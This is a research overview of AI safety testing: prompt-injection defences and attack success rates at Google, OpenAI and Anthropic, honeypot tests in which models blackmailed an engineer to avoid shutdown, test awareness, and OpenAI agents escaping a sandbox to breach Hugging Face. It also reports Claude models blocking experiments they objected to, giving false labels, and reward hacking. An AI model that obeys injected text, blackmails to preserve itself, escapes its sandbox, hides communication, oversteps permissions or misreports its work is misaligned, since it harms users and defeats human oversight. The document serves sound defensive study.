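Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) give the more detailed account in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They attacked Gemini 2.0 and used what they learned to train Gemini 2.5.

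Each of their test conversations contains a private detail, such as the user's passport number. The user makes a harmless request, for instance to summarise the latest email, and that email contains the attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds only if Gemini uses a tool to send the attacker that exact detail. The attacker doesn't know the detail or the conversation in advance, so the same text has to work on many users. For each scenario, the researchers generated 2,000 artificial conversations, let the testers develop attacks on some of them and measured success on others. They report the success rate of each tester's best attack.

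Two of the three testers, TAP and Actor-Critic, have a language model write attacks in ordinary language and revise them when they fail. The third, Beam Search, adds random text. In every scenario, at least one tester succeeded against Gemini 2.0 without defences in more than 70% of test conversations, and a highly successful attack cost less than $10 to develop. The tests left out the further safeguards around the model in the public version of Gemini.

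People found the first successful attacks by hand, but Google was developing new models too quickly for manual testing to keep up, so Shi and colleagues turned to automated testers.

### From a successful attack to a training example

To build the training set, the researchers generated conversations with many tools, topics and private details, so that the model would not learn to expect attacks in only one setting. They then collected successful attacks from the three testers and gave them to a fourth program, which adapted them to other situations and produced many thousands more.

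Each example also needs a good answer for the model to imitate. A flat refusal would be a poor answer, since the user only asked for a summary. The researchers added a warning about private data after the malicious email, had the model answer again, and kept the answers in which the attack failed. A classifier helped them select the answers that still carried out the user's request. Because a Gemini model had written these answers, training on them was less likely to disturb its other abilities. The researchers also used reinforcement learning, which doesn't need prepared answers.

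The model's training included attacks that used the email tool but excluded the calendar tool. The calendar results therefore show how well the training carries over to an unfamiliar tool, but not how well it carries over to an unfamiliar method of attack.

### Old attacks and renewed attacks

The researchers first replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks that the testers had developed against Gemini 2.0. The prompts involved five tools that were absent from the training data. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5.

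They then ran the testers again, this time directly against Gemini 2.5. The table gives the success rate of each tester's best attack when the target was a passport number.

| Tool | Tester | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, used in training | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, used in training | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, used in training | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
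| Calendar, kept out of training | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, kept out of training | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, kept out of training | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues describe this as an average reduction of about 47%, by which they mean percentage points, since the average of the six rates fell from 89.4% to 42.1%. The average fell by almost the same amount for both tools, which suggests that the training carried over to the calendar. But an attacker can choose the method, so the highest rate for each tool matters more than the average, and the highest rate for the calendar barely changed. TAP also found its best calendar attack in 2,160 queries, half as many as it had needed against Gemini 2.0.

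The researchers point out that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had relied on the replay test alone. Part of the gap between 18% and 94.6% arises because the first figure covers a large collection of attacks and the second covers only the single best one. The settings also differ. Their conclusion still holds, since a real attacker would also look for the best attack and use it.

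The 0% for Beam Search may also be misleading. When the researchers tested other defences on Gemini 2.0, old attacks outperformed renewed ones in 8 of 24 comparisons. They suspect that a defended model sometimes gives an automated search too little useful feedback to improve an attack, even though the model remains vulnerable. Developers therefore need to run both old and renewed attacks.

### Effects on ordinary tasks

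Adversarial training (training on attacks) can make a model worse at ordinary work, but Google found no noticeable loss. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392, level with other leading models, on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers.

That is reassuring about the model as a whole, but isolating the effect of the training would require a comparison with a version of Gemini 2.5 that had not received it. A chat leaderboard also doesn't test whether an agent has become too suspicious. An agent might now ignore an emailed to-do list that its user has asked it to work through.

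The lack of such a version also makes the attack results harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 was generally more capable than Gemini 2.0, and Google believes this made it easier to attack in ordinary language. If so, the training helped more than the table suggests. The researchers had been testing successive Gemini models since early 2024 and had not seen resistance improve as much as ability. Some models that followed instructions better were easier to attack.

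The added warning about private data takes much less work than special training, and it did better against TAP on the calendar. TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the warning and no special training. Against Gemini 2.5, which had the training, it succeeded 6.2% of the time with the warning and 94.6% without it. The warning tells the model not to reveal private information, which is a drawback for users who want their agent to do things like send a passport number to an airline. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning might do less well against longer attacks than in their simple test, where the attacker needs only one extra action.

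### OpenAI's cycle for the Atlas browser

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar cycle for a product already in use. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can view pages, click and type for the user. The agent can encounter hostile text on any website and in emails, shared documents and calendar invitations.

OpenAI's tester is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack the agent. Before it settles on an attack, it can try a draft in a simulator, which runs the agent and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. This record is more informative than a report of success or failure, which matters when the harmful task takes tens or hundreds of steps. The tester then revises the draft and tries again. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's full reasoning to outsiders, so its tester has an advantage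 over a real attacker.

In OpenAI's published demonstration, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent found a planted email in the inbox and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead.

When the tester finds a new class of attack, OpenAI retrains the agent, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed. Staff also use the records to improve monitoring, the safety instructions given to the model and other safeguards. After one round of this work, shortly before the December post, OpenAI gave all Atlas users a newly trained agent.

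The attacks that prompted this update came from OpenAI's own tester. OpenAI says it can also feed real attackers' techniques into the cycle, but it gives no example of doing so. It can learn of these techniques through the automated monitoring, outside experts and bug bounty listed on its page about prompt injections. Google's training attacks also came from automated testers, although the researchers modelled their scenarios on early internal tests and publicly reported attacks.

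In its December post, OpenAI reports that the tester found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports, which is evidence that the search was useful. OpenAI gives no success rates for attacks before or after retraining, and doesn't report whether the new agent resisted attacks from any other source or became worse at ordinary browsing. It also changed the model and the surrounding safeguards in the same update, so even a fall in successful attacks on users would not have shown which change was responsible.

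### Training the attacker and the defender together

In July 2026, OpenAI published more figures for a later tester, GPT-Red, which it trained alongside a varied group of defending models (*GPT-Red*, 2026). GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a genuine failure. The defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so they could not do well just by refusing to act. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

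By the end of its training, GPT-Red could successfully attack nearly every model OpenAI tried, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The largest version, Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. OpenAI says that ordinary capabilities did not suffer and that it also checked for unnecessary refusals.

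Retraining did not eliminate every known weakness. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of direct attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI says only that these attacks succeed less than 10% of the time against Sol.

For browser agents, the more relevant figure is the success rate of indirect attacks, which arrive in web pages, files and other outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that these succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, about 75 times the rate for direct attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with its next flagship model in September, gives a resistance rate of 99.79%, so 0.21% of the attacks succeeded. At these rates, 10,000 indirect attacks on each model would succeed about 377 times against Sol and 21 times against Astra.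 The tests cover several kinds of agent and do not measure Atlas itself.

### Success rates for browser agents

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes rates specifically for browser use. It describes 129 test environments that Anthropic never uses to train its models. Each contains an attack by a professional tester, and Anthropic chose the environments so that the agent always encounters the attack, either in the text of a page or in a screenshot. A program checks whether the agent carried out the malicious instruction. Each environment allows ten attempts.

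Anthropic ran the models alone and then with auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards. Auto mode checks incoming content for injected instructions and uses a separate classifier to block dangerous actions. The results below are for models using extended thinking, so they reason at length before acting.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, model alone | Environments with at least one success, model alone | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode |
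|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

Opus 5's failures were concentrated in 11 environments, where about 48 attempts succeeded. Where an attack worked at all, it worked more than four times in ten on average, so an attacker who found such a weakness could expect to use it repeatedly. With auto mode, no attacks succeeded in 129 environments. This is a good result, but it is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2% of similar environments.

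Mythos 5 failed about 30 times as often as Sonnet 5, a model of the same generation, so a developer can't assume that one model's failure rate applies to the next. For the same reason, the table is limited evidence about later releases such as Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are covered in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September.

Rates from different tests are even harder to compare. In an earlier evaluation of its browser extension, Anthropic reported a rate of 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. That test used an automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment, so the 8.0% doesn't mean that Opus 4.5 was safer than Opus 4.8.

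Other developers have published less. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 models and Meta's Llama software. It found that only Anthropic had published browser tests, and it found no published injection test for Gemini 3, although Google had been unusually open about Gemini 2.5 a year earlier.

### Overfitting to the tester

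Automated testing reduces dependence on past attacks because it can find many weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on attacks against GPT-5.1, in scenarios that GPT-Red had not seen in training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, and the human testers succeeded in 13%.

This comparison does not show whether GPT-Red finds the attacks that people find. GPT-Red failed in 16% of the scenarios, and based on these figures, all the human successes could have been in those scenarios, although that is unlikely. A developer needs to know how much the human and GPT-Red successes overlap before replacing one kind of tester with the other.

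Training can also overfit to the kinds of attack the tester tends to write. Google's researchers used the same three methods to produce training attacks and to test the result, and they acknowledge that protection against other methods is impossible to quantify. OpenAI measured resistance to GPT-Red in held-out environments. This tests whether the model resists GPT-Red in new settings, but a different attacker might write quite different attacks.

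*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which people wrote attacks against AI agents. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and government institutes. Gray Swan and its partners later built a benchmark of 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models. These attacks came from 28 further scenarios in which participants attacked leading models. Anthropic ran the benchmark on its own models and its competitors' models.

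| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

GPT-Red's attacks worked on GPT-5.5, and training on them made GPT-5.6 highly resistant to GPT-Red. Against the human attacks in this benchmark, however, GPT-5.6 Sol did hardly better than GPT-5.5. Of the three GPT-5.6 models, Luna had the lowest failure rate (2.94%) and Sol the highest on OpenAI's own test of indirect attacks, but Sol did best and Luna worst on the human attacks.

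A large gain against the tester used in training and almost none against human attackers looks like overfitting to the tester, though the evidence has limits. Anthropic is a competitor reporting a test on which its own models came first. The two tests also count success differently, and the benchmark is a fixed set of attacks.

Anthropic's results show a different mismatch. Mythos 5 did well against the human attacks, with an attack success rate of 2.6% within 15 attempts, but badly in the browser environments. A developer that tested only the human attacks would have thought the model much safer for browsing than it was.

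SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and has limited ability with attacks hidden in images. Browser agents often work from screenshots, so training them mainly on GPT-Red's attacks may give them little practice with attacks hidden in images.

More variety in the tester would probably help. In earlier research, OpenAI developed ways to train testers to produce varied, successful attacks. But even a varied tester has limits its developer doesn't know about, so the retrained agent also needs to be tested on attacks from a tester that wasn't used in training. OpenAI did this for jailbreaks with Astra, taking half the prompts in its fixed tests from an attacker that had produced no training data. Astra also resisted a separate group of held-out attackers better than its predecessors had. These results suggest that training against one attacker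 can improve resistance to others, at least for requests made directly by a user.

The same division would suit the company's email agent. Staff could train the agent on attacks from two automated testers and keep a third tester's attacks, along with those from the company's bug bounty, for testing. Once staff train the agent on the reserved attacks, they need new ones for testing. The same problem arises when a developer trains on tasks close to a failed test. Independent researchers have found that defences are weaker against attacks adapted to them, so the reserved tester should be free to revise its attacks against the new agent.

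Safeguards outside the model depend less on which attacks the tester found. A rule that requires the user's approval before the agent emails a stranger works the same way whatever text prompted the email. In Anthropic's browser test, adding auto mode to Opus 4.8 lowered the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.08%, a larger improvement than switching to Opus 5 without auto mode. Every environment in that test contained an attack, so the result doesn't show how often auto mode blocks something the user wanted. The company would have to measure that on ordinary email before deciding how much its agent may do without asking.

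## Training Claude on examples close to a known failure

A model can also misbehave without an attacker. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which its own models and those of other companies blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. It then compared several ways of training the behaviour away, some using examples close to the failed test and others using quite different material.

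This failure was not a security breach but happened in a test, for which researchers had invented the company, the emails and the victim. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* says the company had never seen Claude do anything comparably extreme in the real world. The case is still relevant to incident-based training, because after a real incident a developer must also decide how closely its new training examples should resemble the record of what went wrong. Researchers can also rerun a test on differently trained versions of one model, which is rarely possible with a real incident.

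### The blackmail test

In the best-known scenario, the model works as an email assistant with a goal set by its operator, such as serving American interests. It reads that the company is about to wipe it and finds evidence that Kyle, the manager in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. The model can accept the decision, object to it, or threaten to reveal the affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has never blackmailed anyone in the test.

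Anthropic later added scenarios in which a model can sabotage a competing AI's research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call these scenarios honeypots because they give the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave.

*Teaching Claude Why* (2026), a longer account of the research by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, attributes the behaviour to a gap in the safety training rather than to training rewards that accidentally encouraged it. Nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, in which Claude answered a user without access to tools such as email. The researchers suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from its original training text, including science fiction about hostile AI. In one sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude.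 That fits their explanation, although the rate was still high under its own name.

### Near-copies of the test

The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots. They recorded its responses and used another model to remove every conversation in which Claude misbehaved. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining conversations lowered its average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypot tests from 22% to 15%.

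That is a small improvement from 10,000 examples of the right behaviour in nearly the same situation. The examples may have shown the model what to do without giving it much reason to do it. In one example, staff emails suggest that an AI assessing damaged fishing boats should sabotage a rival system. The AI declines in one sentence and spends most of its answer on the boats.

For the next version, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions for writing its responses, then deleted the instructions before training. In the best set, they told Claude to be open about uncertainty, respect established rules, and argue against a rule it found unjust but leave the decision to people. The responses now explained why the misconduct would be wrong, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. These explanations appeared in the visible answer because the researchers had turned off Claude's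 private reasoning.

In the third kind of data, which the researchers call difficult advice, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and asks Claude what to do. In one published example, staff at a power company must approve any automated defence that could affect more than 10% of the network. Attackers have learned to exploit the approval delay, and the security architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to pick a number, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests automating only the measures that are easy to reverse.

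| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size | Average misbehaviour on three honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, good behaviour only | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies with reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Near-copies with reasons, larger set | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users with a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

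Training on the advice data matched the best result from the near-copies with about 1/28 as much text, even though none of the advice data shows an AI agent resisting a temptation of its own.

### Results on a different test

On the honeypot tests, the last two datasets in the table look equally good. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, in which one AI model puts another in many kinds of simulated situation and looks for misbehaviour. Training on the near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour in that assessment. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall result.

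This is overfitting in safety training. Training on enough near-copies of a known failure almost eliminated it, but the researchers saw no sign of improvement elsewhere. They consider this risky in itself, because the problem remains but the test that used to reveal it no longer does.

Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the only production models Anthropic trained on near-copies, followed the same pattern. Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action twice in about 52,000 honeypot prompts. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on user dilemmas instead. Opus 4.5 is also later, larger and different in many other ways, so this comparison supports the experiment's result but would prove little alone.

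The experiment also does not isolate the effect of distance from the test, because the advice data went through an extra step. Claude compared each answer with Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the answer to fit it better. When the researchers left out this step, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%, barely below the starting rate. Dropping an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised it only to 2%, which could be chance. Training on material unlike the test therefore helped little until the answers were very good. To separate the effect of distance from the effect of rewriting, the researchers would have to rewrite the near-copies in the same way and see whether the resulting model still did worse on the broader assessment.

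The advice data was also not fully independent of the failure. The researchers first gave a model a summary of the behaviour that worried them, an AI taking extreme action in its own interest, and asked which principles in the constitution were relevant. They used their knowledge of the failure to identify those principles, but left out the details of the scenario.

The chatbot company could do the same with a failure of its own. Suppose its email agent deletes a customer's complaint about the agent during a test. Training it on thousands of examples in which an agent leaves a complaint alone might teach it only not to delete complaints. The company could add conversations in which a clerk asks whether to "lose" an awkward report, or a manager wants to edit a log before an audit, with answers that explain why the record matters to other people. It would then test the agent on a different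 kind of situation, such as whether it admits to sending an email to the wrong person.

Kutasov and colleagues think it sensible to train on near-copies of a failure when the fault is narrow, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak, as rapid response does. They considered the blackmail a symptom of something broader. A developer has to judge whether a fault is narrow before it can be sure, and a broader test can then show whether the repair has reached beyond the original fault.

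### Documents and stories

Another approach was to change what the model expects of AI in general. The researchers generated fictional stories in which an AI behaves well, along with documents about the constitution in formats such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. They trained a model on this material, then gave it a short course of ordinary chat training. A collection of more than 300 million tokens reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and a version with more emphasis on stories reduced it from 65% to 19%.

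These figures can't be compared with the 1% from the advice data, because the models here started with much less safety training and the percentages refer to blackmail alone. The result is notable because the stories were not about blackmail, and many described nothing more dramatic than a difficult conversation with a user. Adding about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know why the stories worked. They wrote many of them to show an AI with good "mental health", able to set boundaries and stay calm, but they say any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked equally well.

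According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic wrote on X that the original cause of the blackmail was internet text portraying AI as "evil and self-preserving". The stories of good behavior make this more plausible, but only indirectly, since good examples could help whatever the cause. A direct test would be to remove the hostile portrayals of AI from a model's original training text and retrain it from scratch, which would be very expensive.

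Later training could also have undone the improvement. To check, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller model, three of which had read the constitution documents, and gave all four the same reinforcement learning on harmlessness. The versions that behaved better at the start continued to behave better. In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the standing instructions in chat-based training tasks and added descriptions of tools, which the model never needed. Results on the honeypot tests improved somewhat faster than with the plain tasks. The users' requests were the same in both cases, so a developer may be able to broaden its existing safety data without writing new requests.

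### What a perfect score can show

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model is broadly safe or has merely learned to handle one kind of scenario. A test helps only to the extent that the two kinds of model would score differently:

odds after the test = odds before × P(perfect score | broadly safe) ÷ P(perfect score | narrowly repaired)

Suppose the two possibilities seem equally likely at first, and a broadly safe model would get a perfect score on the old test 99% of the time, while a narrowly repaired one would get it 95% of the time. A perfect score then raises the probability that the model is broadly safe from 50% to only 51%. On a new test that the narrowly repaired model would pass 30% of the time, the same score would raise it to about 77%. These percentages are invented, but in Anthropic's experiment the near-copies and the advice data led to almost the same result on the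 old test.

Using many prompts doesn't solve this problem. Anthropic's fifty thousand prompts were similar variants of a few core scenarios. If a model has learned to handle those scenarios, testing it on another thousand variants will add little.

Publishing the test makes the score even less informative. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 because Anthropic had finished the original training of both before it published the blackmail research, so that training could not have included descriptions of the test. Later models may well have been trained on many articles that describe the test and say that blackmail is the wrong answer.

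Even without training on near-copies, a developer can overfit to a test by using it to choose between datasets. Kutasov and colleagues say that iterating through many variants of the data was one of the most important parts of their work, and they measured those variants on the honeypot tests. If they tried enough variants, some would have scored well partly by luck. They describe the tests as held out from training, which is true of the examples in the advice data, but they still used the scores to judge which data looked best. The broader assessment gives some protection against this, provided nobody also used it to choose between datasets.

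### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave well because it recognises the scenario as a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Sonnet 4.5's responses mentioned a possible test in about 13% of the conversations in an automated assessment, especially the strange ones. Anthropic took this as an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic, but stood by its judgement that the model was safe. However, Apollo Research, an outside organisation that had tested the model, warned that the low deception rates might be "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Dataconomy, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 flags its own AI safety tests*, 2025).

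Anthropic also examined the model's internal activations. During training, signals associated with fake or suspicious content became much stronger when the model read honeypot scenarios. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* notes that these signals also appeared when it read the blackmail emails. Anthropic's researchers then suppressed the signals with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it runs. Misbehaviour increased in some tests, but never above the level of Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. The researchers concluded that awareness of testing explained some, but not all, of the improvement over those models.

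Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, report a later experiment in which suppressing test awareness raised Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate on the original scenario from 0% to about 7%. Steering can disturb a model in other ways, so the model would not necessarily blackmail a real person at that rate. But the increase does show that the score of zero depended partly on the model recognizing the test.

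Training on near-copies may well make a model better at recognizing tests, since reading thousands of artificial temptations gives it practice in spotting them. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed the near-copies and other training material that it thought was making the problem worse. An early version of the model mentioned testing less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but by the end of training it mentioned testing about as often. Anthropic suspects that teaching Opus 4.5 to think about the motives behind a request also taught it to consider that the request might be a test. If so, the advice data may have contributed to the problem too.

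Recognition seemed to affect Opus 4.5's behavior less. When researchers suppressed it, blackmail increased only slightly and the results of the other two honeypot tests did not change. Even so, Anthropic stopped using these tests as its main evidence about this kind of risk.

Anthropic had already expressed similar doubts about Haiku 4.5, the first model in its run of perfect scores. When it released Haiku 4.5, it declined to publish the model's full results on the honeypot tests. The model had often identified them as tests, so the company did not trust the results to show what it would do in a real emergency. The run of perfect scores that Anthropic reported in May 2026 therefore begins with a model that had trained on near-copies of the test and often recognised it.

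### New failures in models that pass

Lynch and colleagues looked for failures in other simulated settings and found several in Claude models that no longer blackmail anyone. The study is only partly independent of Anthropic. Its first author works at a company called Theorem but did the research on an Anthropic fellowship, and two of the other four authors work at Anthropic.

In one scenario, an AI research agent objects to an experiment, and the project's leader tells it to proceed. Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13 and Opus 4.8 in 5. Each time, the model told the team what it had done. No Claude model sabotaged the work in secret, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of 20 runs.

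Another experiment tested models on labelling training data, a job developers often give them. A Claude model read records in which another Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and had to say whether that model had complied. The prompt warned that records labelled "non-compliant" would be used to train future models out of such refusals. Claude Mythos Preview gave the false label "compliant" 86% of the time, and Opus 4.8 74% of the time. When the researchers changed the warning to say that records labelled "compliant" would be used this way instead, the rates fell to 17% and 3%.

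This matters to a developer that has a model label its incident records, because the model's objections could affect the next round of training through false labels. Giving the models an option to decline made false labels much less common, but Mythos Preview still gave them 4% of the time and Opus 4.8 17% of the time. The company in the example should have people check a sample of the labels, especially on subjects where the model might disagree with the purpose of the training.

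The researchers searched for scenarios and adjusted them until something went wrong, sometimes while testing particular Claude models. The resulting rates therefore show that failures exist but give little idea of how common they are in ordinary use. The failures also differ from blackmail, since most involve a model acting on a moral objection when it should have stated the objection or refused. Training a model to reason about ethics could conceivably make this more likely, though Lynch and colleagues did not compare models with and without such training.

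heise describes the blackmail problem as now considered solved. Anthropic is more careful, and says its methods for auditing models cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own. Kutasov and colleagues add that most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models, that they can't fully explain why some methods worked, and that other developers may get different results. They don't expect this training to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training tasks reward cheating, which requires repairs to the tasks themselves.

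Lynch and colleagues want to turn their scenarios into fixed tests that all developers can use. That would make comparisons between models fairer, but developers would soon read about these tests too, and some would train on them. The chatbot company could use the shared tests to compare models. It could also keep a second set private, as it does with the attacks it reserves for testing its email agent, and have people who have not seen its training data write that set.

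## OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), observers consider the incident the first real case of AI systems escaping their developer's control, a danger that researchers had long discussed.

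The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each ran in a sandbox, an isolated computer that OpenAI had tried to cut off from the internet. OpenAI ran the test without the cybersecurity safeguards it uses in its commercial products, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. An internal research model about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the damage, and Sol played a smaller part.

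METR, which evaluates AI models, studied the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's figures, reported in ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack.

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. It also shows how the company handled each of the several warnings staff saw in the two months before the intrusion.

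### Warnings from May to July

The first signs came during training on 8 May, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach without the internet. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent searched for a way around the internet restriction and failed. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a request for it in a shared service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the same service to reach the internet.

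Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. This was more than six weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

Agents gained administrator access to the package service on 26 June. The next day, a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that the agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

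The detector had worked, and the responders had found the cause within a short investigation, but the decision was wrong. OpenAI doesn't explain why it was made, but agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so behaviour that would be alarming on an ordinary office network may have looked like part of the test.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the package service crashed it. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorised account and other evidence that agents had taken control of the service. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known route to administrator access and told the software's developer about the flaw. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

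Just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents regained internet access by another route. Later that day they started a new message board. On 10 July an agent found that someone had left working credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts exposed online, and it shared them with the other agents. Early on 11 July agents obtained secrets from Hugging Face's own servers. By 13 July they had run commands on dozens of those servers and copied four private code repositories.

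OpenAI noticed none of this at the time. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert about activity inside OpenAI's own network exposed the agents on 19 July, eleven and a half days after they had regained internet access. On 20 July investigators found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, which linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

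### Why the July repair failed

The repair of 5 and 6 July worked as its designers intended, but it held for about 47 hours. After the rebuilt package service came online, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, so an engineer checking only the old route would have called the repair a success.

The main weakness remained, because every sandbox could still reach a shared service with access to the internet. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, a security engineer's critique, calls this a classic failure of isolation and argues that designers should assume a sandbox will eventually fail. Fixing one vulnerability in such a service leaves the undiscovered ones in place, and OpenAI was running agents assigned to find vulnerabilities.

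The repair also left the model unchanged. The agents that built the second message board ran on a research model OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the first board and the internet access were available. Rebuilding the service wiped the old messages, but the model may already have learned that a channel like this was worth looking for. After an AI agent causes an incident, its developer has to investigate what the model learned as well as the damage.

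OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July also did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Yet an internal team had seen the board in late May, and on-call staff had identified it eight days before the 5 July response. Nelson and colleagues' warning about superficial searches fits this case well. Knowing about the board would have given responders a reason to ask what else the agents had told one another.

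A similar incident occurred two weeks later, on 19 July, when agents running on another internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access.

### What the old transcripts showed

After the incident, investigators searched millions of transcripts from past training and evaluation runs, which contain the models' actions, final answers and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). OpenAI had held much of this evidence for months, but nobody had known exactly what to look for. The investigators used their knowledge of the incident to improve the recall of the monitors that read the transcripts.

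OpenAI made good use of hindsight by running the same improved monitors over early and late stages of training. This comparison can show whether a behaviour became more common, even if the monitors miss some cases. However, monitors tuned to known misconduct are little help in detecting other kinds. OpenAI also published the trends without a false positive rate for the search, so the size of the increases is hard to judge.

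The transcripts showed that training had sometimes rewarded agents for going beyond what they were allowed to do. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not see. It gained access to the hidden original, copied it and received the reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, although the website had no function for this. It took control of the computer it was using, changed the time and was also rewarded. Both are cases of reward hacking, in which an agent earns the reward without doing the task as intended.

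This kind of probing became more frequent over part of a training run that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but the more serious ones, such as messages that shared data, became much more common. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, concludes that the rewards may have contributed to what the model did in July.

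That caution is appropriate because the trend has two possible explanations. The rewards may have taught the model to probe, or the model may have found more opportunities to probe as it became more capable during training. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare models trained with and without the faulty tasks. The next section describes an experiment on flawed training environments.

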